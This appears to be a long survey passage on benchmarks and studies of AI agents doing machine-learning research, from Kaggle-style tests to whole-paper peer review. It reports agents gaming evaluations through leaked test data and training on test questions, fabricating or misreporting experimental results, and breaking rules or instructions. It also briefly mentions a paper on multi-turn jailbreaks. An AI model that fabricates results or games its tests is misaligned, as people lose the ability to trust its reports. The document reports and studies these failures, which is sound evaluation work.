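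A month later, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, whose team includes several people who built AIRS-Bench, reported that AIRA2 had beaten the record on 11 of the 20 tasks. After inspecting the solutions by hand, they accepted only six, because the other five had exploited shortcuts such as contamination and leaked test data. Six is still more than the original agents' four, but AIRA2 had far more to work with, since it used stronger models and normally runs on eight processors. According to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), a later paper that uses the test, each record is the best public result at the time the benchmark came out. An agent could therefore beat the record on a task after people had already done much better.

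*NatureBench* (2026) compares AI agents with published results in the natural sciences, using 90 tasks from papers in ten *Nature*-family journals. Twelve agents attempted the tasks without web access. The strongest, running on Claude Opus 4.7, beat the published result by a clear margin on 17.8% of tasks and matched it on 47.8%. In nearly half of the successes that passed a check for cheating, the agent had turned the scientific problem into a familiar kind of prediction task. Choosing the wrong method was the most common cause of failure, at 45.1%.

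### How good are the human results?

Chan and colleagues point out that people often have weeks or months for a Kaggle competition, while agents have a day. People can also work in teams. Extra time has helped agents less than this difference might suggest. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it got 100 hours instead of 24, and AIRA2's best version went from 72.2% to 76.7% with 72 hours.

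Feedback may matter more. Competition entrants can often submit up to five times a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard. In MLE-bench, the agent can only check that its file has the right format, so it has to judge its own progress, and its judgement can be badly wrong. In one case that Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe, an agent's scoring code compared words with numbers and reported a perfect result whatever the program predicted. They therefore gave AIRA2 a separate program that, like a public leaderboard, scored each attempt on data whose answers the agent couldn't see. With AIRA2 running on Gemini 3.0, this raised its average percentile rank after 24 hours from 56.8 to 71.8. Without the separate scoring, two more days of work brought no improvement.

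Human entrants had these advantages, so a medal may understate what an agent can do. But anyone can enter a Kaggle competition, and many people submit only one or two quick attempts, which makes the median entrant easy to beat in some contests. Difficulty also depends heavily on which contests an evaluator picks. Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, claimed that its agent beat more than half of human competitors on Kaggle. Chan and colleagues found that AIDE, using the best models available at the time of that claim, would have beaten the median entrant in only about 10% of their 75 competitions.

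Many of the original entrants also competed before today's pretrained models existed. An agent that downloads one benefits from years of research that those entrants couldn't use, so a gold medal in an old competition doesn't show that the agent would beat the same people now.

Published records vary even more in how hard they are to beat, and nobody knows how many people have tried. On the ride-sharing task in AIRS-Bench, the agent's average error was 1.153, beating the record of 1.185. The record came from a general forecasting model that its developers had never tuned on the ride-sharing data.

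## Can AI systems improve on a method when nobody knows the best answer?

Much machine learning research has no published record for an agent to beat. The researcher with the image classifier has a working program and wants to raise its accuracy, but nobody can tell her how high it could go. Several tests put an agent in her position. The agent usually starts from working code and keeps trying to improve it until its time or money runs out.

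### One cycle, step by step

Autoresearch is one of the simplest versions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, publicised it in March 2026. The agent has to improve the program that trains a small language model on one graphics processor. According to *AI Agents Auto-Optimize Nanochat LLM Training on One GPU*, an unofficial summary, a cycle goes roughly like this:

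1. The agent reads its instructions and the training program, and chooses a change. It might raise the learning rate, which sets how strongly the model adjusts itself after each batch of text.
2. It edits the program and starts a training run, which always stops after five minutes.
3. The program tests the new model on text it has not seen and prints a score in bits per byte, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Lower is better.
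4. If the score has improved, the agent saves the new version and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the old version.

Because each run has a fixed length, a change that makes the model learn more from each batch but slows the program down is kept only if the gain outweighs the delay. The short runs also allow many attempts. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days.

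The last step can mislead the agent because two runs of the same program end at slightly different scores. If the agent compares one run of each version, a change that does nothing will look like an improvement half the time. Over hundreds of cycles, an agent can collect many useless changes this way. Careful evaluators require repeated runs before accepting a result.

### Beating the methods in a paper

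*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is an early collection of such tasks. Its 13 tasks, listed in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), include classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, predicting house prices, and playing an Atari-style game and the prisoner's dilemma. Evaluators record whether the agent beats a supplied baseline and score its intermediate submissions. Solutions to such familiar problems may have been in the agent's training data, so a win is weak evidence of research ability.

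*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses newer problems. It takes five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025, on topics such as teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones. It keeps each paper's data, scoring program and the older methods used for comparison, but removes the paper's new method. The agent has to invent a replacement that beats the older methods. The five papers provide 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply a method to a different data set or setting. The agent can search the web, but only for material from before October 2024, and it cannot open 160 addresses connected with the papers.

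An agent running on GPT-5 tried each paper three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It completed an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks and beat the best older method on the main sub-task in 1 of the 15 attempts. That attempt was on a paper about explaining predictions from time series. It also beat the published method on average on one of the two measures (0.589 against 0.463), but on the other it scored 0.525, below the older method's 0.573.

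Garikaparthi and colleagues also divide the agent's score by the published method's score, which can make a failed attempt look almost successful. On the task about learning new categories, the agent's best attempt reached 94% of the published result. The older method that the agent started with reaches about 99% by the same calculation, so the agent would have done better to submit it unchanged.

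The small budget doesn't seem to explain the failures, because the best attempts rarely improved when the team gave them another 12 hours and $10. Two stronger agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, completed more sub-tasks but were also unreliable. All these models are from 2025.

*MLS-Bench*, from May 2026, has stricter controls. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent may edit only one component of a system, such as the training objective. It can't change the scoring program or train for longer than the human methods did. Where the task involves the model's design, the agent also can't use a model above a set size. Without this limit, some agents beat the best human method simply by building a bigger model. The agent can read the code of at least three strong human methods, and its own method must work in at least three settings. The task score is the geometric mean of the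 scores in those settings, so a method that scores zero in one setting scores zero overall.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models on the full test. It averaged 28.1 with its first proposal and 36.0 after up to three test runs, against 42.6 for the best human methods. It beat those methods in two of the twelve research areas, robotics and optimisation. So the agents often couldn't match methods whose code they had been given, even though submitting a copy of one would have scored about as well as the original.

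### Improving a small language model

After its first and longest stage of training, a language model can continue a text but is bad at following instructions. Post-training is the further training that turns it into a usable assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one of four small models that has not been post-trained, one of seven tests on which to raise the model's score, and ten hours on one processor. The agent gets no starter code or training data, so it has to find data on the web and write the training program itself.

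In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Versions post-trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had reached 9.9%.

Much of this gain may come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Raw models often produce the right answer in the wrong format, and they average 18.1% without training when the prompt includes a few worked examples. For this reason, Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily and to find further progress harder. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a later result above that level, though on only one of the four models. GPT-5.6 Sol raised that model's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, about four-fifths of the way to the 44.8% scored by the developer's version.

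Agents sometimes beat a model's developers on a single skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling, which means writing correct commands for other software, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google was building a general assistant, while the agent had to improve only this test score. The same agent trained three of the four models on the test's own questions, apparently because the public data set labels them as training data. Rank and colleagues used an LLM judge to catch such cases and gave those runs the raw model's score. The 89% presumably passed this check, but the judge can make mistakes.

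### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, until its error on unseen text falls to 3.28. On the main track, the fastest time on eight processors wins. Entrants cut the record from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under a minute and a half by March 2026. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted four records that credit an AI agent. In all four, a human shared the credit and the agent was built specially for this kind of work. METR describes the agents' contributions as "relatively shallow".

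On another track, the winner is whoever needs the fewest training steps, and entrants may change only the optimizer (the rule for updating the model during training) and related settings. In spring 2026, Prime Intellect let two agents work on this track for about two weeks, and they made about 10,000 runs (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex with GPT-5.5 in 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

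But people helped the agents. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but also to stop rule-breaking or restart an agent. The agents also relied on the human entrants' public submissions. Before the final stage, the human record had moved ahead of both agents, which then overtook it by building on the newest human techniques. Claude found one of these techniques only because someone had restarted it.

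Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes a stricter experiment with 18 models and 153 runs. The agents had no internet access and started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The latest human claim, not yet an official record, was 2,600 steps. To prove an improvement, an agent had to train the model eight times and bring the average error below 3.27859. The margin below 3.28 kept the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand.

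| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Running time | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

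These are the best of several runs, since Prime Intellect usually started at least three per model and continued the most promising one. GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 in the spring, when it could read human submissions, but did worse without them, reaching 3,234. It also had far less time and no staff to redirect it in the later attempt, so losing access to human ideas may explain only part of the difference.

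### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster, and calls Claude "superhuman" at this part of research.

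Speed-ups multiply, so three separate changes that each make the code 3 times faster make it 27 times faster together, and a fourth makes it 81 times faster. Going from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up therefore takes fewer discoveries than it might seem. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training should not be expected to speed up as much. It puts more weight on how models compare with each other and with people on the same code. The comparison with people is less informative, because we know how long a person needs to reach a 4-fold speed-up but not how far the same person would get in a week.

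### Is this research or trial and error?

If most progress in AI is incremental, as Anthropic argues, these tasks test real research ability. The company adds that large-scale progress depends mainly on how many experiments a team can run and how quickly it gets the results. The speedrun offers some evidence that improving a score on a small task can produce methods useful elsewhere, since techniques that entrants developed on its tiny model were later used in frontier models.

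Prime Intellect's August experiment also suggests that agents don't succeed just by running more experiments. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when the company compared the models after equal numbers of experiments. Most of the models found similar ideas, but the weaker ones often dropped a good idea after one unlucky run or a crash caused by their own bug. The stronger ones repeated borderline experiments, removed parts that had stopped helping, and went back to rejected ideas once the rest of the program had changed. Opus 5 set a new best result by retuning a setting it had given up on earlier.

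Kirgis and colleagues object that tests with a fixed score leave out the choices that trial and error can't make. In the speedrun, people had made those choices before the agents started. They decided that reducing the number of training steps was worth pursuing, found a model small enough to train in minutes, and wrote a program that tests for success. An agent that makes a hundred poor guesses and one good one does well in this setup, because rejecting the poor guesses takes little time. But Autoresearch stalls where most guesses fail, as on some tasks in *FML-bench* (2026).

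In one *MLS-Bench* experiment, automated search methods received scores from only two of a task's three settings. With more searching, their scores in those two settings improved or held steady, but their results in the hidden setting got worse, because the search was fitting the visible scores instead of finding a better method.

In the other experiment, agents working on the first stage of language model training had to plan their own tests. Normally they could test three ideas on the full-sized model. Here they could spend the computing time of the first two tests as they liked, for example on many short runs with smaller models. Researchers at AI companies face a similar choice, since they can't test every idea at full scale. Of the five models, only GPT-5.4 improved with this freedom, and the others mostly did worse. This suggests that agents rely heavily on someone else having set up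 a reliable test that takes little computing time. The experiment was small, with five tasks and models from early 2026.

Neither these tests nor RE-Bench measures whether an agent can choose a worthwhile problem. High scores can therefore support Anthropic's claim about experiments with a fixed goal, but not a claim that agents are ready to direct research.

### New ideas or better tuning?

A rising score doesn't show whether an agent had a new idea or adjusted an old one well. The most direct test of this was one stage of the spring speedrun, in which Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents could no longer just combine techniques from papers and earlier entries. Neither agent could improve on the baseline under this rule, although both beat the human record when they could reuse existing techniques. Even in August, with stronger models, the company saw no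 fundamentally new method. Every successful technique resembled something already in the literature, which the models may have read in training.

Agents elsewhere also stayed close to familiar methods. In *PostTrainBench*, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, the standard technique of training on example answers, and spent its effort on the data and settings. In *ResearchGym*, more than 20 attempts at the task about learning new categories followed the same basic recipe under different names. Experts who reviewed *MLS-Bench* submissions found that agents usually recombined parts of the human methods they had read and presented the result as new.

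*MLS-Bench* also compares agents told to invent a method with agents told to tune an existing one. The weaker models scored higher when told to tune, especially after several rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same either way. They may be as good at inventing as at tuning, or they may tune even when told to invent. The experts' description of Opus 4.6 as a careful tuner that seldom redesigns anything makes the second explanation more likely.

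But a good idea may not be enough. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their agent a short description of each paper's missing method, and it still did worse than the older methods on the tasks where it got a result on the main measure. On a task about training a simulated robot, the agent understood the idea and wrote a sensible plan, but its program never generated the artificial training data the method depends on. It scored 71, while the published method scored 4,101. These agents were failing at engineering as well as invention, but the newer models in the August speedrun are much better at running experiments.

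It is also unclear how strict the standard for "new" should be. Human entrants borrow from each other's submissions too, but Prime Intellect applied its novelty check only to the agents, so we can't tell how many human records would have passed. METR adds that it is hard to measure how much AI systems contribute to problems like the speedrun relative to the human effort involved, and that published reports favour successes.

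## Can AI systems carry out a whole study, and who should judge it?

The tests described so far end in a number or a known result, but a whole study ends in a paper. Suppose the researcher with the image classifier gave an agent only a broad topic, such as when altered copies of photographs help a program learn, and asked for a publishable paper. The agent might report that rotated copies help with photographs of food but not of street signs. No verifier can score that paper, so someone has to judge whether the question is interesting, whether the experiments support the answer, and whether the answer is new.

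Language models, anonymous conference reviewers, and researchers who had already worked on the same question have all judged papers by AI systems. The last group has been the harshest so far. But the groups have mostly judged papers by different systems, so part of the difference in their judgments may come from the systems.

### Language models as judges

The 201 tasks in *MLR-Bench* come from workshops, the smaller meetings held alongside leading machine learning conferences. Each task gives the agent a workshop's overview and list of topics, so the agent has to find its own research question. It proposes an idea, turns it into a detailed research proposal, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Evaluators can test all four stages together or a single stage.

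Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each score the work on a ten-point scale, and the final score is their average. The rubric depends on the stage. For example, the judges score ideas on novelty and feasibility, and experiments on soundness. For experiments, they also read the log of what the agent ran. The ideas of six models averaged between 7.7 and 8.1 overall. Papers that three models wrote from an agent's experimental results averaged only 5.9 to 6.6, with the lowest scores for soundness.

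The experiments were the weak point. In about 80% of cases, the coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results, even though their instructions banned invented data. Typically the code failed and the agent reported results it had never obtained. The experiments covered only ten of the 201 tasks, so the 80% figure comes from a small number of papers, and the agents used models from 2025, which are now old.

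To check the judges, the *MLR-Bench* team recruited ten machine learning experts who had reviewed for leading conferences. An LLM judge and a human agreed almost as often as two humans did. The LLM judge is therefore about as good as one more reviewer, which is a low standard if human reviewers often disagree. Of the two LLM judges, Claude gave the experiments much higher marks than Gemini did, and the agent that ran those experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude may have favoured work that resembled its own, or it may give higher marks in general. LLM judges are also poor at predicting which ideas will work, as Zhang and colleagues found when they compared ratings of novelty with performance.

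A much larger experiment ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints (papers made public before peer review). In it, 35 laboratories let close to 1,000 agents do computational research. The laboratories chose the models, the general topics and the budgets, and the agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote 936 studies, each with its code and data. The agents also criticised each other's plans in 229 chat rooms. One laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers. The organisers published their results on 19 November in a report that has not been peer reviewed, whose title translates as "A Community of AI Scientists".

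Two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with recent preprints by people, without being told who had written which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, a Russian news report, gives the average marks out of ten:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
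| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

These marks may not show that agents already run more careful studies than people do, because hiding an author's name doesn't hide the author's style, and a language model may reward careful-sounding prose. Other evidence from the same experiment also shows that a judge can learn little from reading alone. According to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, agents followed up serious review comments by rerunning the code and checking the data, and this overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The wording could mean that about half of these papers reached a wrong main conclusion, or that about half of the serious objections were wrong. These were disputed cases, so the same rate may not apply to the other studies.

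The organisers observed that the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, which fits the lower marks for novelty. It is unclear how independent the agents were, because the laboratories reported their own level of human involvement and nobody fully verified it.

In a study described by the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 10 of 37 machine-written manuscripts passed automated review, but human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in the accepted work. Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025 for papers with an AI system as the main author, used AI reviewers only as a first filter. They cut 315 submissions to 80, and human reviewers helped choose the final 48, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*. One of the three prizewinning papers investigated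 whether an AI agent could fool AI reviewers with bad papers. The organisers' paper, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), describes people as co-authors and co-reviewers, so the conference didn't test agents working alone.

### Blind peer review

Scientific conferences already judge whole studies by having reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it and recommend whether to accept it. If a developer submits a machine-written paper, the same reviewers judge it by the same standards as human-written papers.

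Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built AI Scientist-v2, a system that invents an idea, runs experiments on it and writes the paper. To find experiments that work, it tries several versions at once and builds on the promising ones. Sakana entered three of the system's manuscripts in a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. The paper describes an automatic way to get a language model to break its safety rules over a conversation of several turns. Main proceedings are usually harder to get into than a workshop, but people helped Zochi prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

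Kirgis and colleagues argue that acceptance is weak evidence of research ability because it depends so much on chance. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. Both figures can be true because most papers are rejected. For example, if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, then about 12 papers are accepted only by the first committee and about 12 only by the second, so each committee rejects about half of the papers the other accepts.

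Two committees that each picked 25 of 100 papers at random would disagree on about 37. Real committees disagree on fewer, so peer review carries information. The disagreements may also concern mostly middling papers, in which case a bad paper would have a much smaller chance of acceptance than these figures suggest. But generating papers is inexpensive, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a one in ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one acceptance.

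Readers therefore need to know how many papers a developer submitted. Sakana submitted three. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that a team submitted one, about training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method of tracing a network's errors back to the settings that caused them. The artificial life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted it as a main talk. A single submission rules out hidden rejections, but people still helped. The researchers checked the work thoroughly and edited the manuscript, and they describe the system as a tool they used to produce the paper.

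Peer review also isn't designed to catch invented results. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line, and conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, so some papers go to people who don't know the subject. A reviewer with only a few hours would have little chance of noticing that an experiment described in a well-written paper was never run.

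### The researchers who had already done the study

In Kirgis and colleagues' study of two unpublished papers, the graders had spent months on the agents' questions, so they knew those questions better than an anonymous reviewer could. The team calls this design a shadow evaluation because the agent follows a human study without seeing it.

One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was about models that make predictions from tables, such as medical or financial records. Their accuracy can fall without anyone noticing when new records differ from the examples the model relies on. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect this without knowing the correct answers, ignore harmless changes in the data, and exploit something special about this kind of model.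 Kirgis and colleagues call the two studies Personas and TabPFN, the second after a well-known model that makes predictions from tables.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It could search the web, rent processors, hand parts of the work to subagents, and check its spending and remaining time at any point. It could also have its drafts reviewed by three outside AI reviewing tools and by a subagent that saw only the finished paper. People intervened three times, to repair a fault in the scaffold, to add a day to the five-day deadline, and to ask for a more readable version of each paper.

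The graders used a NeurIPS review form, on which higher marks are better:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected most to its central argument. The agent had tested several signals inside the model, found none of them useful and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen knew from his own research that those signals fail, but a few failures can't show that every other signal would fail. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm based only on the model's predictions, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier work. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is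 no better than guessing.

David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, criticized the agent for picking its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) by hand. He also thought the main measurement might be circular, because the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait. This could make the agent's control over the model look better than it was.

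The agents' reading of the literature impressed both graders, and Africa found one result significant. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave in many other ways. The agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers does not have this effect.

### Why the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. One was poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. The agents started with their most ambitious idea and rejected ideas too quickly after testing them on small or artificial data sets, so each rejection left them with a less interesting idea.

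The agents also responded to criticism unimaginatively, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the review subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. But it listed the fatal faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

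A person in this position might have started again, but the agents never did. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and then stuck to its negative conclusion, although it had more than 100 hours left. The experiment may have encouraged this, since the agent had to produce a paper and had no option to report that it had failed.

The agents also used their resources badly. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two runs cost $1,130 and $1,235. Seven hours before the deadline, one agent announced that it had finished, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

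The fifth failure was that the agents lost track of their instructions. The evaluators had told them not to start writing for 48 hours so that they would explore more ideas, but a subagent could lift this ban if it judged the exploration sufficient. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

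None of these failures involved invented results. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught the error each time. By contrast, *MLR-Bench* found fabrication, though its models and instructions were also different.

### How much two rejections can show

Both runs used the same model and scaffold, so the failures could have come from either. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent tested its ideas on real data with distribution shift, which the first agent had done only at the end. Otherwise it failed in much the same way. Its experiments were too small to settle the question, and it made no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly, but this time by spending too fast. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on testing hypotheses and leaving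 only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

After the rerun, a fault specific to OpenClaw is an unlikely explanation, but a better scaffold might still have helped. A reader raised this objection to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology in which two of the study's leaders present the results. Budgeting time, calling in reviewers and deciding when work is good enough may depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. The team did ask a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold after some trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single results, and none of them seemed to fix the underlying problems.

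The grading wasn't blind, and Africa's review shows that the graders may have preferred their own approach to the question. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a formal review, he wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Both graders are also co-authors of the study that reports the rejections, and the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves in a runaway process. But they recruited collaborators with other views, and before the experiment twelve of the co-authors gave a median estimate of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Most of the co-authors also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen.

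Bias probably can't fully explain the verdicts. The AI reviewers had no paper of their own to defend, but they raised many of the same faults, and most of their verdicts on the later drafts were weak rejections. The breach of the page limit is a matter of fact. The team has also published the reviews and, for the study that is now public, the agent's paper and logs, so other experts can check the verdicts and challenge them.

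The comparison lacks a human control, because nobody asked a researcher who was new to either question to write a paper in six days. The rejections show that the agents fell short of a leading conference's standard, but they don't show that a person would have done better in the same time. The original researchers took months and used far more computing time, though Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents only one question from each paper and set the budgets with the original researchers' advice.

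Another reader of AI as Normal Technology argued that researchers can state their question properly only after they have done the work. If so, the agents had an advantage, because people who already had an answer wrote the questions for them. An agent that had to find its own question, as in MLR-Bench, would face a harder task.

Agents might do better on smaller questions that need less creativity. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study in other fields, had a similar result. Nine systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote follow-up papers on 15 open problems, mostly in the physical sciences. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions that scientists had set. An LLM judge failed 114 of them on integrity, most often because the agent claimed work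 it had never done or contradicted its own records. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the system that passed this check most often.

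## How do AI systems compare with human experts on the same task?

The study by Kirgis and colleagues included no human researchers working under the same conditions as the agents. A fair comparison needs people who start from the same point as the agent and work for the same amount of time. Evaluators have managed this mostly for engineering problems, where a program can score the result.

The best-known comparison is *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 61 human experts and several AI agents on the same seven machine learning problems. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored much higher than the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agents.

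### Seven problems on one scale

In one of the seven environments, Optimise LLM Foundry, the participant gets a program that fine-tunes a language model and must make it run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The program initially takes 300 seconds. The reference solution, a strong solution that a person wrote beforehand, takes 94 seconds. The participant can time every new version, so a bad idea wastes only a few minutes.

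The Scaling Law Experiment gives much less feedback. Companies can't afford to try many settings on a very large training run, so they train small models and use the pattern in the results to predict the best settings for the large run. The participant does the same on a smaller scale, but doesn't see the score until the end and so has to judge whether the prediction is any good. In one of the other environments, the participant fine-tunes GPT-2, an old language model, to answer questions. In another, the participant builds a scaffold that helps a model solve programming contest problems in Rust.

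The raw results come in different units, so Wijk and colleagues rescale them as MLRC-Bench does, with the starting solution at 0 and the reference solution at 1.

How an AI system compares with human experts can depend on the scoring scale. The fine-tuning program initially takes 300 seconds to run, and the reference solution cuts this to 94. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model got the program down to 47 seconds, which the company describes as double the human baseline score. This matches the ratio of the two running times, 94 / 47. If the score is based on seconds saved, the same program gets 253 / 206 = 1.23, and a participant who cut the running time to 197 seconds would get 103 / 206 = 0.5.

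The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%, so the reference solution is a demanding standard. An agent that scores 0.9 falls short of it but scores higher than roughly three-quarters of the expert attempts.

### What it takes to collect expert scores

The 71 attempts, about ten per environment, add up to 568 hours of specialist work. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, the experts' pay alone would be about $85,000, and every new environment with ten attempts would add $12,000. The evaluator would also have to pay for processors and for staff to recruit and supervise the participants. These costs probably explain why other evaluators reuse the original human scores. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench in 2025, it took its human results from Wijk and colleagues.

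Suppose an evaluator wants a similar baseline for the image classifier. The easiest people to recruit are those she already knows, who may be unusually skilled or interested in the project. She can screen them with a short test or by checking their work history, but how strictly she screens affects the result. If Wijk and colleagues had been able to screen out everyone who went on to score zero, the average human score would have been 22% higher (1 / 0.82 = 1.22), even though nobody would have done better work.

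The researcher running the comparison also has to decide who attempts which problem. Machine learning engineers specialise, and someone who is very good at speeding up training code may never have predicted the results of a large run from small ones. Letting people choose their problems produces a baseline for specialists, as in PaperBench. Assigning problems at random shows what a competent engineer can do with an unfamiliar problem.

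How experts are paid affects how hard they try. A flat fee gives them little reason to continue after the first working solution, while a bonus that rises with the score encourages them to use the full eight hours. A very large bonus for the top score might encourage people to try risky ideas, which would lower the average score but raise the best one. Participants may also work differently if they know the evaluator will compare them with an AI system.

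### Scores at two, eight and 32 hours

Wijk and colleagues compared people and agents at several time budgets:

| Total time per environment | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored 4 times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored 2 times as high as the best agent |

Every human attempt lasted eight hours, so the two-hour human scores only show how far people had got by then. An expert with eight hours may spend the first two reading the code and setting up tests, and would probably work differently with only two. The agents' lead at two hours may therefore be partly due to the study design. A fourfold lead can also be small in absolute terms, since 0.2 is four times 0.05 and both are poor scores.

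Nobody worked on a problem for 32 hours. As Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, point out, the 32-hour human score is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. The agents' scores for long budgets are also the best of several shorter runs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which follows the original method, describes the calculation in detail:

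1. The agent attempts each problem 24 times, with a limit of two hours per attempt.
2. The evaluators draw 16 of the 24 results at random, which makes 32 hours of work. The same result can come up more than once. This technique is called bootstrapping.
3. They keep the highest score among the 16.
4. They repeat the draw many times to see how much the highest score varies.

A draw of 16 has a 1 − (23/24)¹⁶, or 49%, chance of including the single best of the 24 results, and a 75% chance of including at least one of the best two. So the 32-hour score mostly reflects the agent's best two or three attempts at each problem, and an agent that usually fails but occasionally does very well can score highly. This is reasonable if the user can tell which attempt is best, as she can when the score is a program's running time. It would be misleading for the Scaling Law Experiment, where the score is hidden,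 so Google DeepMind averages the results there instead of taking the highest.

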